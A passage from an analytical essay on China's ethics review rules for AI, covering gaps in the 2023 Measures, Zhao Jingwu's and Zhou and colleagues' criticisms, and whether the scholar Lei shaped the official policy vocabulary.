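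The AI measures partly address this problem. Applicants must name the intended users and plan for continuous monitoring, so the committee has to consider use as well as research. But the measures apply mainly to research and development, and the review covers the developer's project. It is unclear whether a hospital that buys a finished model and starts using it needs a review. Chongqing's 2024 guideline on ethics review is clearer because it also covers the supply and use of AI. A similar national rule would solve much of the problem.

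The yearly check also suits AI poorly, because a developer can update a model every few weeks, whereas a drug stays chemically the same during a trial. The developer has to report changes that affect the risk, but minor changes can go through a simplified review by two committee members, and it may be hard to tell beforehand which changes are minor. Some harms also develop slowly. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may appear only after months of use, so a committee could not detect it by reviewing a project plan.

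Anyone may file a complaint under the 2023 Measures, including people who were never research participants. This may be the most useful provision for people harmed by a released system. But an emergency patient would have to know that a model had ranked them before they could complain, and the Measures do not require the hospital to tell them.

Prior review is still worth having because reviewers can question the training data or demand tests on neglected groups before release, when problems are easier to fix. But it can't replace monitoring after release, and a developer with an approval may be tempted to act as if it could.

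### Zhao Jingwu's criticism

Zhao Jingwu, a law scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, doubts that the reviews achieve much even before release. In *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025), Zhao argues that ethics review in China is often a formality and that the existing system can't effectively control the ethical risks of AI. Zhao traces this to confusion about what the review is for, which leaves its scope, standards and procedure vague. The review rests on social norms without legal force, so in Zhao's view its result is a moral judgement about whether a project is reasonable.

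Zhao therefore proposes a narrower role for ethics review. Only organisations working in sensitive fields would have to form a review committee, which Zhao distinguishes from a general ethics committee. Reviews would concentrate on new ways of applying AI, projects with unusually serious ethical risks, and large technology companies that act as gatekeepers. Regulators would then consider the results together with a security risk assessment when deciding what measures to take.

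Zhou and colleagues had reported similar problems a year earlier. Because grant applications had tight deadlines, many committees approved the paperwork without examining the project, and some never returned to it after the funding arrived. Most companies in AI and similar fields had no committee, and some organisations knew of the requirement but avoided it. Zhou and colleagues drew a different conclusion from Zhao's, calling for better training, clearer standards, regional committees for small institutions and tougher punishment.

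Zhao's proposal seems more realistic in the short term, because China has too few qualified reviewers and a narrower scope would let them spend longer on the projects that matter. Linking the review to a security assessment would also give it consequences. However, a narrower scope wouldn't make committees independent, so a gatekeeper company's committee could still approve whatever the company wanted to launch. Somebody would also have to decide which fields are sensitive. The 2026 AI measures adopt parts of both approaches, keeping the sensitive-field condition, as Zhao would, and adding service centres for organisations that can't run a review themselves.

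### Did Lei influence the official rules?

UESTC credits the Nature commentary with shaping central policy, particularly the 2022 Opinions. The commentary came first, and the Opinions use both "ethics first" and "science and technology ethics governance". But a university has an interest in promoting its professors, and the sequence alone doesn't show that the drafters took the terms from Lei. HUST's *Science Frontier* names Lei as first author of the commentary and Qiu as corresponding author, so any credit belongs to the group.

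There is little independent evidence connecting these proposals to China's official rules. In *"Ethics first" reform for medical research in China*, Xu, Liu and colleagues link the change in China's approach to the gene-editing scandal and do not mention Lei. They also find some of the current policies vague, with unclear guidelines for putting them into practice.

Zhang, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel give better evidence that Chinese academics influence policy as a group. When the government circulated a 32-page draft on genetic research, scholars from 16 institutions sent back 40 pages of suggested revisions, and the final version reflected some of them. The three authors don't say that Lei shaped the 2022 Opinions. They know her well, since she set up a discussion forum with them, and would have had every reason to mention it had she done so. They also report that bioethicists and lawyers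 had urged the government to extend ethical oversight to privately funded research, but the medical rules of February 2023 didn't do this. The general Measures that followed in September do cover companies, but the 2022 Opinions had already named companies as responsible for ethics, so this isn't clear evidence that the scholars persuaded the government.

Lei's advice on the medical rules is the best-documented case of her involvement in policy, although the account comes from an essay she co-wrote. It shows that officials consulted her on bioethics and makes some influence on the wider vocabulary plausible, but it is not evidence that she shaped the rules on AI. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI had already called for research on its ethical problems and for an ethical framework, two years before the Nature commentary. The shared phrase *jigong jinli* is also weak evidence, because it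 is an everyday Chinese idiom.
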